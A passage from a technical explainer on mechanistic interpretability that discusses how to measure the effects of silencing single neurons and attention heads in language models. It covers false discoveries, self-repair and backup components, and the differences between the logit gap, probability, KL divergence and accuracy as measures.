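Their test of single neurons is gentler than silencing. The test, which the researchers call crushing, keeps the sign of each entry in the neuron's output vector but sets its size to the average size of the original entries. For example, (3, −1, 0.5, −1.5) becomes (1.5, −1.5, 1.5, −1.5). If the entries follow a normal distribution, the change is about 60% as long as the original vector, whereas zeroing removes the whole vector. A crushed neuron still writes to the residual stream, and the total size of its entries is unchanged, but the differences in size between them are gone. An important neuron could therefore score low if its effect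 depends little on those differences.

The researchers first used gradients to pick 256 neurons per layer. They silenced these one at a time on questions from MedQA, a four-option medical exam test, and discarded those whose effect was no larger than that of random neurons. In each medical model, between 451 and 512 candidates remained. The final test used new questions, and a neuron passed if its effect was more than two standard deviations above the average for random neurons. Between 38 and 66 neurons passed in each medical model, and the researchers call these anchors.

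Some anchors probably passed the cut-off by chance. If effects are normally distributed, 2.3% of neurons with no special effect would pass. For MedGemma, with 512 candidates and 66 anchors, that gives up to 12 false discoveries, or 18% of the anchors. For AFM-OpenMed, with 451 candidates and 38 anchors, it gives up to 10, or 27%. The other four models fall between these two. These figures are upper limits because they treat every candidate as a neuron with no special effect. But if the effects of random neurons have a long tail, like the damage from Wilam's random sets, a different share could pass by chance. Counting how many random neurons pass the cut-off would avoid assuming a normal distribution.

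Zhang and Nanda also used a cut-off of two standard deviations for attention heads, but they measured it from the average of all the heads they tested. The result depends on which heads are tested, because a few very strong heads raise the standard deviation and can leave moderately important ones below the cut-off. Using patching and the logit difference with this cut-off, they detected only one of the three heads that earlier work had identified as copying the right name to the output.

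The effects of the anchors in the medical models replicated on new MedQA questions. On the same questions, the 9 to 31 anchors in each general-purpose model had barely more effect than random neurons, with d at most 0.26. Passing the cut-off was therefore not enough to show that an effect would replicate.

Shreyas and colleagues tested the anchors' combined effect by crushing the 32 strongest in each model at once. In a separate test, they left the output vectors unchanged and replaced every anchor's activation with its average. The clean gaps below were calculated by dividing each reported drop in logits by the same drop as a share of the clean gap.

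| Model | Clean gap | Fall in gap, 32 crushed | Share of clean gap | Accuracy, 32 crushed | Anchors | Accuracy, all anchors averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 18.4 | 1.69 | 9% | −5.7 points | 66 | −14.2 points |
| BioMed-L3 | 12.0 | 1.36 | 11% | −7.0 | 64 | −12.5 |
| AlphaMed-8B | 27.6 | 3.20 | 12% | −8.7 | 64 | −28.4 |
| AlphaMed-7B | 21.1 | 2.70 | 13% | −8.0 | 43 | −12.1 |
| Meditron | 4.9 | 0.64 | 13% | −6.7 | 64 | −13.3 |
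| AFM-OpenMed | 5.3 | 0.53 | 10% | −6.0 | 38 | −6.2 |

In logits, the largest fall is six times the smallest. But each of the six falls is between 9% and 13% of the clean gap, and the losses of accuracy are also similar. This supports expressing falls as shares of the clean gap when comparing models.

Averaging all the anchors lowered accuracy by 6 to 28 points, which is a large drop for a few dozen neurons out of several hundred thousand. But the researchers did not average random sets of neurons for comparison, so we can't say how much of the loss is specific to the anchors. In the crushing tests, which did include random neurons, those neurons matched the anchors only in number and came from all layers.

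### Statistically clear but tiny

The opposite case comes from PubMedQA, a test in which models answer questions about medical research with yes, no, maybe or a fourth option that Shreyas and colleagues added. Crushing one of MedGemma's anchors changed the gap by an average of −0.018, meaning the gap widened slightly. The average for BioMed-L3 was −0.026. Compared with random neurons, both effects had a d of about −1, which is usually considered large, and p-values below 10⁻⁸. But changes of this size alter the odds by only 2% to 3%, and the true widening may be even smaller because the competitor was fixed.

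The d is large because the effect varies little between questions. The standard deviation of MedGemma's effect across questions was 0.030 for anchors and 0.013 for random neurons, so a difference of 0.023 between their average effects is about one standard deviation. Meditron's anchors had the highest d on PubMedQA, 7.9, with an average effect of only 0.047. AlphaMed-8B's anchors lowered the MedQA gap by 0.17 more than random neurons did, but their d was only 1.2 because the effect varied much more between questions. Ranking by d would therefore put Meditron far ahead of AlphaMed-8B, even though its effect was smaller.

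These averages are for silencing one neuron at a time. If the effects of MedGemma's 66 anchors simply added up, silencing them all would widen the PubMedQA gap by 1.2 logits, which is not tiny. The researchers did not measure this combined effect. When they replaced all the anchors' activations with averages, PubMedQA accuracy fell by 0.4 points in MedGemma and 3.3 in BioMed-L3, so there is no sign that either model answers better without its anchors.

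The paper also tests whether the anchors that work against the PubMedQA gap are in later layers than the others. Among the six medical models, the two lowest p-values were 0.002 for MedGemma and 0.011 for BioMed-L3. Holm's correction requires the second-lowest of six to be at most 0.05/5, or 0.010, so BioMed-L3 fails. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction requires at most 0.05 × 2/6, or 0.017, so BioMed-L3 passes. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false discovery, while Benjamini-Hochberg limits the expected share of false discoveries, so whether a borderline result counts as significant can depend on which of these a researcher wants to limit.

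The choice of what to count as one observation can matter even more. Three further models showed the same pattern. Counting their 189 anchors as independent observations gives a p-value of about 0.00005, while counting each model as one observation gives 0.125, the chance that three fair coins all land heads. Anchors in the same model share its weights and training, so only the second p-value is relevant to whether the pattern would appear in new models.

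### Published effects of single neurons

The best-known neuron of this kind is neuron 892 in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large, described in the post *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*. The prompt described someone picking a pear from a pear tree, then continued "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave "an" a probability of 64%. Replacing "apple" with "lemon" made it prefer "a". The researchers ran the lemon prompt with this neuron set to its value from the apple prompt, which restored 50% of the difference between the two prompts' logit gaps. Restoring the whole MLP layer gave 49%, so the rest of the layer made no net contribution.

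A reader in the comments misread the plotted score as logits and concluded that the neuron contributes about 0.4. The authors replied that the score was a share. The post does not give the effect in logits, but we can calculate a lower limit. The probability of "a" on the apple prompt was at most 36%, so the clean gap was at least log(0.64/0.36), or 0.58. The gap on the lemon prompt was negative, so half the difference between the two gaps is more than 0.29.

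The informal experiment on Gemma-2-2B with the Dallas prompt is a much weaker case. Silencing neuron 3428 in layer 18 lowered the lead of "Austin" over "Dallas" by 0.13 to 0.14 logits, but slightly increased the lead of "Austin" over "Sacramento". A different neuron, number 270 in layer 19, accounted for 70% to 80% of a predicted shift of 7.7 logits towards "Sacramento", but this figure is a gradient estimate of the effect of patching, not a measured effect of silencing.

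| Neuron | Intervention | Effect on the gap | Clean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, layer 31, neuron 892 | Value from the apple prompt, used on the lemon prompt | 50% of the difference between prompts (over 0.29 logits) | At least 0.58 on the apple prompt |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18, neuron 3428 | Silenced at the last token | Austin's lead over Dallas falls by 0.13 to 0.14 | Not reported |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19, neuron 270 | Value from a San Francisco prompt | About 5.4 to 6.2, estimated | 6.15 for Austin over Sacramento |
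| MedGemma, strongest anchor | Crushed | 0.036 fall | 18.4 |
| AlphaMed-8B, strongest anchor | Crushed | 0.763 fall | 27.6 |

AlphaMed-8B's strongest anchor has the largest measured effect in logits, but it accounts for under 3% of the clean gap. The GPT-2 neuron may have a smaller effect in logits and still account for half the difference between "an" and "a". Comparing these shares is also imprecise, because patching adds support for the other answer and crushing leaves part of the neuron's output. The neurons therefore can't be ranked from the table, though it does show that single-neuron effects can range from a few hundredths of a logit to several logits.

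### A threshold from neutral prompts

Besides running a random control, which tests other neurons on the same prompts, researchers can test the same intervention on other prompts. Liga and Yu (2025) did this in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, a study of moral judgements in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their prompts had endings such as "Lying to save lives is morally", and they measured the logit difference between words like "acceptable" and words like "wrong". They added a small vector to the output of ten MLP layers at the last token, rather than silencing neurons. The vector pointed towards the model's state on a prompt with the opposite moral judgement.

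To decide which changes were large, the researchers applied the same kind of intervention to neutral prompts, such as "The weather today is", and measured how much the logit difference changed. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these changes, 0.078 logits. At the strongest setting, the logit difference moved towards "acceptable", the expected direction, on 278 of 284 moral prompts, but by more than 0.078 on only 57 (20%). Without the threshold, the intervention would have seemed to work on almost every prompt.

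The threshold has weaknesses that Liga and Yu partly acknowledge. It comes from a small pool of neutral prompts, and they chose the best strength using the same moral prompts for which they then reported results. That strength was 1.2, while the neutral runs only went up to 1.0. If the effect grows in proportion to strength, the threshold should have been about 0.094.

For single neurons they halved the threshold to 0.039 because they expected smaller effects. At this threshold, nudging one neuron in each of two late layers succeeded on 89% of prompts, and nudging five in each succeeded on all of them. The paper calls these successes flips, but a change of 0.039 alters the odds by 4% and would reverse the preference only in a near-tie. A better way to set the threshold would have been to nudge the same neurons on neutral prompts and take the 95th percentile again.

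The method also works for silencing. A researcher can silence the neurons on prompts unrelated to the question, measure the change in the logit difference between the same two answers, and use the 95th percentile of the absolute changes as the threshold. This control shows whether the neurons matter more on the relevant prompts than on others. Silencing random neurons can't show that, but it is still needed as a separate control.

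### Comparing two interventions

Suppose we want to know whether silencing group 1 has a larger effect than silencing group 2. Both interventions should use the same prompts, the same pair of answers, the same token positions and the same kind of replacement. The right quantity is then the difference between the effects on each prompt,

D = Δ1 − Δ2

and the interval should be for the average of D.

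| Prompt | Effect of group 1 | Effect of group 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Group 1 has the larger effect on every prompt, as the last column shows, even though the two sets of effects overlap almost completely. Separate intervals around their averages would also overlap almost completely.

The groups should contain equal numbers of neurons. In the medical study, AlphaMed-8B lost 28.4 points when its anchors were averaged and AFM-OpenMed lost 6.2, but AlphaMed-8B had 64 anchors and AFM-OpenMed only 38. When 32 were crushed in each, the drops were 8.7 and 6.0. Part of the change may come from crushing the anchors instead of averaging them, but even without that difference, the unequal numbers would make the first comparison unfair. If the groups can't be the same size, one can silence 1,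 2, 4, 8 and more neurons from each, strongest first, and compare the effects at equal numbers.

The code must also silence the same thing in both cases. Huang found an existing program that zeroed part of an attention layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads. Its results barely correlated (0.06) with those from zeroing the heads correctly, and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads. The equivalent mistake for an MLP neuron is to zero one entry of the layer's output instead of the neuron's activation. A useful check is to replace the clean activation with the same value, which should leave the gap unchanged.

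Comparing one group's effects on two tasks also requires testing the difference directly, because two nearly equal effects can fall on either side of the significance cut-off. Huang's five heads had a clearly larger effect than random heads on the copying task. Their effect there was 0.139 larger than on an arithmetic task, but random heads produced a difference at least that large in 7.8% of draws. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 prompts per task, the difference shrank to 0.056, and 27.4% of random draws matched or exceeded it, so there is little evidence that the heads are specific to copying.

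## Why a small change can hide an important neuron

A neuron can matter a great deal and still have a small measured effect, because later parts of the model may make up for its absence. Suppose the clean gap between Mary and John is 2.0 and one neuron supplies 1.0 of it. We would expect silencing that neuron to lower the gap to 1.0. But if a later neuron that is normally inactive now adds 0.7, the gap only falls to 1.7, and the measured effect is 0.3. Researchers call this self-repair. Its size is the difference between the direct and total effects:

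repair = direct effect − total effect = 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7

If the repair is negative, silencing the neuron did extra damage further on, for example because later neurons needed its output.

### How later components compensate

The later neuron in this example is a backup. It adds little or nothing while the first neuron is working and takes over when that neuron is silenced.

A later neuron can also compensate by no longer opposing the first one. Suppose the first neuron adds 1.0 to the gap, and a later neuron reacts by subtracting 0.7. Silencing the first neuron removes the 1.0, but the later neuron then stops subtracting 0.7, so the gap again falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call this anti-erasure.

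The measured effect of the first neuron is the same in both cases, but other runs tell them apart:

| Silenced | Gap if the later neuron is a backup | Gap if the later neuron cancels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| First neuron | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Later neuron | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Both | 1.0 | 1.7 |

If the second neuron is a backup, 0.3 understates the first neuron's effect in the intact model. If it instead cancels the first neuron, 0.3 is the pair's combined contribution, and the first neuron has a much larger effect on its own.

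Normalisation can produce repair without any other neuron responding, because a fall in the scale from σ to σ′ enlarges whatever remains of the gap. For a neuron with direct effect d at the clean scale and no other route to the logits,

m = (m0 − d) × σ/σ′

With a clean gap of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio σ/σ′ of 1.02, the new gap is 9.69, so the measured effect is 0.31. If the direct effect were only 0.1, the gap would rise to 10.1, and the neuron would seem to oppose the right answer.

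### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how whole layers compensate for one another. They gave Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model, 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and measured the logit of the model's top answer rather than the difference between two answers' logits.

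"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" found that, for most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. It was expected to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt later ones. In one example, replacing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. The paper calls this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLP layers also tended to lower the logit of the top answer, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted that answer was removed. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

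Compensation occurs in Chinchilla 7B, which was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Compensation can therefore arise without dropout, although Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout causes backup heads.

Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads from models that included GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-7B. They measured the logit of the correct next token on up to a million tokens of ordinary text, rather than on factual prompts. For many heads in later layers, the rest of the model partly compensated for the removal on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The compensation varied widely from token to token, and sometimes it exceeded the direct effect, so that removing the head improved the prediction.

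Part of this repair came from MLP neurons. In Llama-7B, one neuron out of 11,008 in the last layer made up for at least 10% of a chosen head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Many of the strongest repairing neurons had been lowering the correct token's logit, and lowered it less once the head was removed. The strongest neurons varied by token, and for one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens. Picking the strongest neurons separately for each token makes repair look concentrated in fewer neurons than it is. About 40% of neurons in the last layer changed a little, and many of these changes cancelled out.

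Normalisation compensated for around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this as a rough figure, partly because they had to limit each token's share to between 0 and 100% to get a usable average. The effect on σ also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head, σ fell on all the selected tokens when they zeroed its output, and on 91% when they used its output from other text.

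### Eleven heads in GPT-2 small

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed measurement of backups in terms of the gap, again for attention heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, they used GPT-2 small and sentences like the one about milk, for which Wang and colleagues had identified three main heads that copy the right name to the output, and eight backups. Gong and colleagues zeroed these heads separately and together. The gap was 2.57 before any heads were zeroed.

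| Heads silenced | Separate effects added up | Effect of silencing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 main heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Silencing all 11 heads reduced the logit difference by 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects. Silencing the backups reduced it by 0.30 while the main heads were working, and by 1.02 (1.30 − 0.28) once the main heads had been silenced. Silencing the three main heads together revealed nothing more than silencing them separately, because the backups were still working.

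The small effect conceals large changes in the heads' direct contributions to the gap. The main heads had contributed 2.52. Removing them raised the backups' contribution from 0.57 to 1.68 and that of the other 133 heads from −0.77 to +0.39. About half of the compensation therefore came from these 133 heads, which on balance stopped opposing the right name.

Gong and colleagues tested whether the backups' response supported the gap by removing the main heads while holding the backups' outputs at their clean values. The gap fell by a further 0.57. Normalisation doesn't explain most of the backups' response, because they kept about 80% of their growth in importance when σ was fixed at its clean value.

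### Why a dormant backup looks irrelevant

Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups are invisible to the usual measurements. With the numbers from the start of this section, their construction becomes

m = 1 + q + 0.7 × (1 − q) × b

Here q is 1 when the main neuron is present and 0 when it is silenced, and b is the backup's activation, normally 1. While q is 1, the last term is zero whatever the value of b, so silencing the backup doesn't change the gap, and the slope of the gap with respect to b is also zero. An irrelevant neuron that has an activation of 1 but doesn't appear in the formula matches the backup in activation, slope and silencing effect, so no score built from those three numbers can tell them apart. Once q is 0, silencing the backup lowers the gap by 0.7, but silencing the irrelevant neuron still has no effect.

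Their score, conditional co-ablation, measures the effect of silencing each candidate twice, with the main set present and with it removed, and subtracts the first result from the second. A component that is equally important in both conditions scores zero. If the effect were measured by the logit gap alone, the backup above would score 0.7 − 0 = 0.7. Gong and colleagues instead measure the effect over the whole vocabulary, as the variance of the changes in every token's logit, with each token weighted by its clean probability.

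The change in a candidate's effect on the logits includes every interaction between the candidate and the main set. With one main neuron, the interaction is the joint effect minus the two separate effects, or 1.0 − 0.3 − 0 = 0.7. With three main neurons, there are also interactions among groups of three and four components. The two measurements give the sum of all these interactions without testing each combination.

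On GPT-2 small, the score separated the eight backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ordinary silencing, but only four of the eight were among its top eight heads. When Gong and colleagues removed other trios of heads that did similar damage instead of the main set, the AUC dropped to about 0.40. The result therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much their removal disturbs the model.

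The proof covers only measurements of one component at a time, and real backups are not completely dormant. Checking which heads tend to be active together with the main ones in the intact model identified backups with an AUC of 0.93. For a researcher who already has two answers to compare, a simpler measure did better. The change in each head's direct contribution to the gap after the main heads are removed reached an AUC of 0.971, partly because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups in much the same way.

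The score is best used to draw up a shortlist, because the evidence for it is weaker away from these labels. Removing the eight heads it ranks highest along with the main heads gave gaps that differed by an average of 0.99 from the gaps with the documented backups removed. For eight random heads, the average difference was 1.24. In 12 tests covering four kinds of main set, the score's rank correlation with directly measured repair averaged only 0.12.

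### Redundancy and counterweights among neurons

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found something similar in MLP neurons. Their paper, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, describes six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Before testing the six, they zeroed nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers. They measured the KL divergence between the clean and altered predictions, which is zero when the two are identical.

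| Neurons removed from the group | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The most damaging two | 0.65 |
| The most damaging three | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Neuron 11888 in layer 14 could produce most of the group's effect by itself. Keeping it and removing the other five neurons gave a divergence of 0.68. Yet removing only this neuron had almost no effect, so a search that silenced one neuron at a time would have missed the strongest member of the group. But in another group, which copies text from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

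These figures could arise even if the neurons don't compensate for one another, because KL divergence depends on probabilities, which hardly move when one answer is far ahead. Suppose only two answers are possible, and six neurons each add 1.5 to a logit gap of 8, with no compensation. Removing one neuron gives a KL divergence below 0.001, and removing all six gives 1.3. The logit gap, however, falls by 1.5 for each neuron removed. Measuring it for the "an" neurons would therefore show whether they compensate or whether the probabilities hardly move because one answer is so far ahead.

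Ahmad and colleagues did measure a gap, the one between "True" and "False", and they dispute the idea of a backup that switches on. In each of their four models, one or two neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the preference for the right verdict. They changed these neurons' activations in steps and measured how much later components contributed at each step. On their dose scale, with λ = 1 for the clean run and λ = 0 for a neutral value, the contribution was close to a straight line:

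contribution = own part + slope × λ

Of 81 later components, mostly neurons, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 components counterweights because they favour the right verdict more as the main signal weakens. The proportion may not hold for neurons in general, since the team had picked components whose output vectors promote or suppress words related to truth. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at two doses in between, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. A component that switched on only below some threshold would not give a straight line.

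Both later neurons in the table near the start of this section fit this formula with a slope of −0.7. The backup has an own part of 0.7, so it contributes 0 on the clean run and 0.7 when the signal is gone. The cancelling neuron has an own part of 0, so it contributes −0.7 on the clean run and 0 when the signal is gone. A dormant backup may therefore be a counterweight whose two terms happen to cancel on the clean run.

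The data from Gong and colleagues also support this. When they weakened the main heads in four equal steps, the average effect of silencing a backup rose almost exactly linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. "Self-repair" is therefore a somewhat misleading name, since the model doesn't need to detect any damage.

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. This is probably because swapping one neuron's activation for its value on a nearly identical prompt changes the length of the residual stream much less than replacing an attention head's whole output with its output on unrelated text.

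### Testing for hidden effects

The easiest test is to compare the neuron's direct effect with its total effect. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the total effect is 0.3, something later in the model is compensating for the silenced neuron. This comparison can miss compensation for an early neuron that acts only through later layers, because such a neuron has almost no direct effect.

Silencing the neuron while holding later components at their clean outputs, one group at a time, shows which of them compensate. In the example, holding the later neuron fixed raises the measured effect from 0.3 to 1.0, whether that neuron is a backup or a cancelling neuron. Freezing all later components at once is less informative, since it also blocks any useful signal that the silenced neuron sends through them. The same method works for normalisation if σ is frozen at its recorded clean value. Gong and colleagues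 first replayed the recorded values in an unaltered run and checked that the logits stayed within 0.001 of the originals, which is a good way to catch coding errors.

Joint silencing then distinguishes a backup from a cancelling neuron, as the table shows. Testing every pair is impractical, because GPT-2 small's roughly 37,000 neurons form about 680 million pairs. Instead, one can silence the neuron of interest, estimate every other neuron's effect from gradients, and subtract the estimates made on the intact model. For attention heads, this difference found the documented backups with an AUC of 0.911. The neurons whose estimates grow most can then be silenced to measure their effects directly.

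Patching in the opposite direction can also reveal a backup. Heimersheim and Nanda compare a component and its backup to an OR gate, in which either input is enough. Losing one input doesn't change the gate's output, but if both are lost, restoring either one brings the output back. A researcher can therefore start from a corrupted prompt, on which both neurons have lost their signal, and restore one of them instead of silencing it on the clean prompt. In the example, restoring the first neuron raises the gap by 1.0, and restoring only the backup raises it by 0.7.

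### What a near-zero effect means

A near-zero total effect shows that, on these prompts and with this replacement value, the model can keep nearly the same logit difference without this neuron as long as the rest of the model is free to respond. The total effect is the right measurement for predicting what deleting that one neuron would do, because it includes any repair by the rest of the model.

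A small change in the logit difference after silencing a neuron does not show that the neuron did nothing in the intact model, or that it can safely be deleted along with others. Each of the six "an" neurons could seem unimportant when silenced alone, while the other five remained. For the same reason, adding up near-zero individual effects is an unreliable way to predict the effect of silencing a group.

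Still, most near-zero effects probably belong to neurons that do little on the prompts tested. Repair is usually incomplete, and if it removes 70% of an effect, a neuron with a measured effect of 0.02 has a direct effect of only about 0.07. Rushing and Nanda add that a few components tend to matter far more than the rest, so they often stay at the top of the ranking despite a large fractional error. The neurons most likely to be overlooked are those near the cut-off and those whose effects are almost completely repaired.

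The evidence that a neuron is irrelevant is much stronger if its direct effect is also near zero and its total effect stays near zero after researchers silence the neurons known to matter. Even then, the neuron could be a backup for something nobody has thought to silence.

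## Checking whether a changed gap is a changed choice

Silencing some neurons can lower the gap between "Mary" and "John" by 3 logits and still leave "Mary" as the model's answer. It can also reverse the gap without making the model write "John", because a third word may have a higher logit than either name. To find out whether the answer changed, researchers have to check other measures alongside the gap.

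### The same change on different scales

The usual alternatives are the probability of the right answer, the logarithm of that probability, accuracy and KL divergence. Accuracy here means the share of prompts on which the right answer is the most likely next token. KL divergence compares the model's whole set of predictions before and after silencing. If a token has probability p on the clean run and q on the silenced run,

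KL = the sum over all tokens of p × log(p / q)

The result is never negative.

The table below compares the measures on two prompts where silencing lowers the gap by 2. The only possible answers are A, which is right, and B.

| Measure | Clean gap of 6 | Clean gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 6 to 4 | 1 to −1 |
| Probability of A | 0.998 to 0.982 | 0.73 to 0.27 |
| Fall in log-probability of A | 0.016 | 1.0 |
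| KL divergence | 0.011 | 0.46 |
| Most likely answer | A, then A | A, then B |

The neurons contribute equally to the gap on both prompts, but A's probability falls about 30 times as far on the second. Ranking neurons by their effect on probability would therefore favour those tested on prompts where the model was nearly undecided. But the model's answer changes only on the second prompt, and to see this from the gap we have to check its sign as well as how much it changed.

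Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate these differences with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". They patched GPT-2 medium one layer at a time and plotted several measures of the result. The rank of the right answer changed sharply around layer 15, where its logit passed those of the last few competing answers, and was flat elsewhere. Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference corresponded to a large rise in probability. After that, the probability and log-probability levelled off, because neither can rise much once an answer is far more likely than the others.

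Accuracy can also make one neuron look responsible for a change that several produced. Suppose the gap is 2.5 and three neurons each contribute 1.0. Silencing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged, so none of them appears to matter. If we silence them one after another, the gap falls to 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and the third appears to be the only one that matters, but only because we silenced it last.

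For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda prefer continuous measures for finding important components and use accuracy mainly to confirm a finished explanation. They advise computing many measures, since each takes almost no extra compute once the model has run. When the measures disagree, they trust the logit difference most. It detects partial effects, it is roughly linear in what each component adds, and comparing the answer with a chosen competitor excludes effects common to both. Its main weakness in their comparison is that general damage to the model can look like a real effect.

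### Where probability and the logit difference disagreed

Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of measure can change which part of a prompt seems important. They gave GPT-2 XL factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", corrupted the landmark's name, then restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. For each measure, they divided the total effect at the landmark's last token by the total effect at its middle tokens.

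| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| A different landmark | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise added to the landmark's tokens | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise, the two measures disagree even about which position matters more. The probabilities give much stronger support to the idea that models look up facts at the last token of a name.

Measuring probability also failed to reveal an attention head that works against the right answer in sentences like the one about milk. Zhang and Nanda restored the clean output of one head at a time in a corrupted prompt. The right name from the clean prompt had an average probability of only 0.03 there, so restoring a head that works against that name could lower its probability by at most 0.03. They counted such a head as detected only if its effect was more than two standard deviations below the average, which meant lowering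 the probability by more than 0.027. Restoring head 10 in layer 11 lowered it by 0.022, so the head went undetected with probability, but the logit difference and KL divergence both detected it.

When they replaced all the names with three unrelated ones, the original right name had a probability of about 0.0005. Probability then missed both heads known to oppose the right answer, while the logit difference could still detect them. This is the main reason they recommend against using probability.

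Silencing neurons on a clean prompt can change the gap a lot while barely changing the probabilities. If "Mary" already has a probability of 0.98, silencing a neuron that lowers its logit can raise that probability by at most 0.02, even if the gap widens by several logits.

### Opposite changes can cancel

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that a change in the logit difference can be positive or negative. Their program tries removing a model's connections one at a time and leaves out those that seem unimportant. In one run of an early version that maximised the logit difference, the reduced model's gap ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, compared with 3.55 for the circuit that researchers had found by hand.

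A reduced model with a gap of 5.0 is not a faithful copy of one with a gap of 3.55, but by this measure it looks like an improvement. When the gap is too high, the program may also discard a component that it would have kept when the gap was too low, so the result depends on the order in which it tries them. KL divergence avoids this because it counts any departure from the original predictions as an error.

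Heimersheim and Nanda describe a similar problem, which they call unsolved. A search that finds half of the components supporting the right answer, and none of those opposing it, may seem to have recovered the whole gap. KL divergence helps, but it also picks up many changes unrelated to the question.

KL divergence can reveal effects that cancel when averaged across prompts, but not the effects of different neurons that cancel on the same prompt. Suppose two prompts each have a clean gap of 2, and silencing a neuron moves one gap to 3 and the other to 1. The average effect on the gap is zero. With only two possible answers, the KL divergences are 0.04 and 0.07, so their average is above zero and shows the change. But if silencing one neuron lowers Mary's logit by 1 and silencing another raises it by 1, silencing both on the same prompt may leave every logit where it was. The KL divergence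 is then also zero, and the effects show up only when the neurons are silenced separately.

KL divergence can also miss a reversal between two unlikely answers, because it weights each token by its clean probability. If "True" and "False" together have a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁸, the gap between them could go from 2 to −2 while the KL divergence stayed below one millionth. KL divergence is also never negative, so it can't show which answer gained.

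Conmy and colleagues found KL divergence the least flawed measure overall in their tests. On sentences like the one about milk, the program using it recovered only heads in the known circuit. Ignoring the sign of each change in the logit difference did not solve the problem, and the program recovered that circuit less well than when the sign was kept. However, when the task was to complete a Python function's documentation, the program did better with the task's own measure, a variant of the logit difference.

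The objection is strongest for automatic searches, which need one number to decide what to remove. A researcher who silences a chosen group of neurons can detect effects that cancel out across prompts by reporting the mean absolute effect as well as the mean.

### The same name task in three models

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, measured both the gap and accuracy in three open models on 500 sentences like the one about milk. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers with about 1 billion parameters. OLMoE 1B-7B has about 7 billion, divided partly among 64 sub-networks called experts, but uses only about 1 billion for any one token. Before any intervention, the results were:

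| Model | Gap | Right name ahead of the repeated name | Right name is the most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.00 | 99.8% | 90.4% |
| OLMo 1B | 3.64 | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 3.95 | 99.6% | 58.6% |

OLMoE gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong name on 99.6% of prompts, but the right name is the most likely token on only 58.6%, because on about 41% of prompts a function word or punctuation mark has a higher logit than both names. For example, if "the" has a logit of 5.5 after "gave a drink to", Mary 5.0 and John 1.0, the gap between the names is 4.0, but the most likely next token is "the".

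Whether the favoured answer is also the most likely token depends on the prompt as well as the model. In another of Xu's tests, the prompt gives the cities where two people live and ends with one person's name followed by "lives in". OLMoE favoured the right city over the other on 91.4% of these prompts, and the right city was the most likely token on 91.0%. Few words other than a city fit after "lives in", whereas many fit after "gave a drink to".

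Xu then replaced the outputs of selected attention heads with their averages. One group consisted of five heads that attend strongly from the last token to the repeated name. Silencing this group in OLMoE cut the average gap from 3.95 to 0.95, but accuracy rose by 0.6 points. At the average gaps, the odds in favour of the right name fell from about 52:1 to 2.6:1, so a model sampling one of the two names would choose the wrong one 28% of the time, up from 2%. A measure based only on the most likely token would not detect this change.

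The logits in the next table show one way this could happen.

| Token | Clean | Silenced |
|---|---|---|
| the | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Mary | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| John | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Gap, Mary − John | 4.0 | 1.0 |

The logit for "John" rises by 3, as we would expect if the silenced heads normally suppress the repeated name. The position of "Mary" relative to "the" doesn't change, so "the" is still the most likely token. On a prompt where "the" has a logit of 4.5, "Mary" would be the most likely token both before and after silencing.

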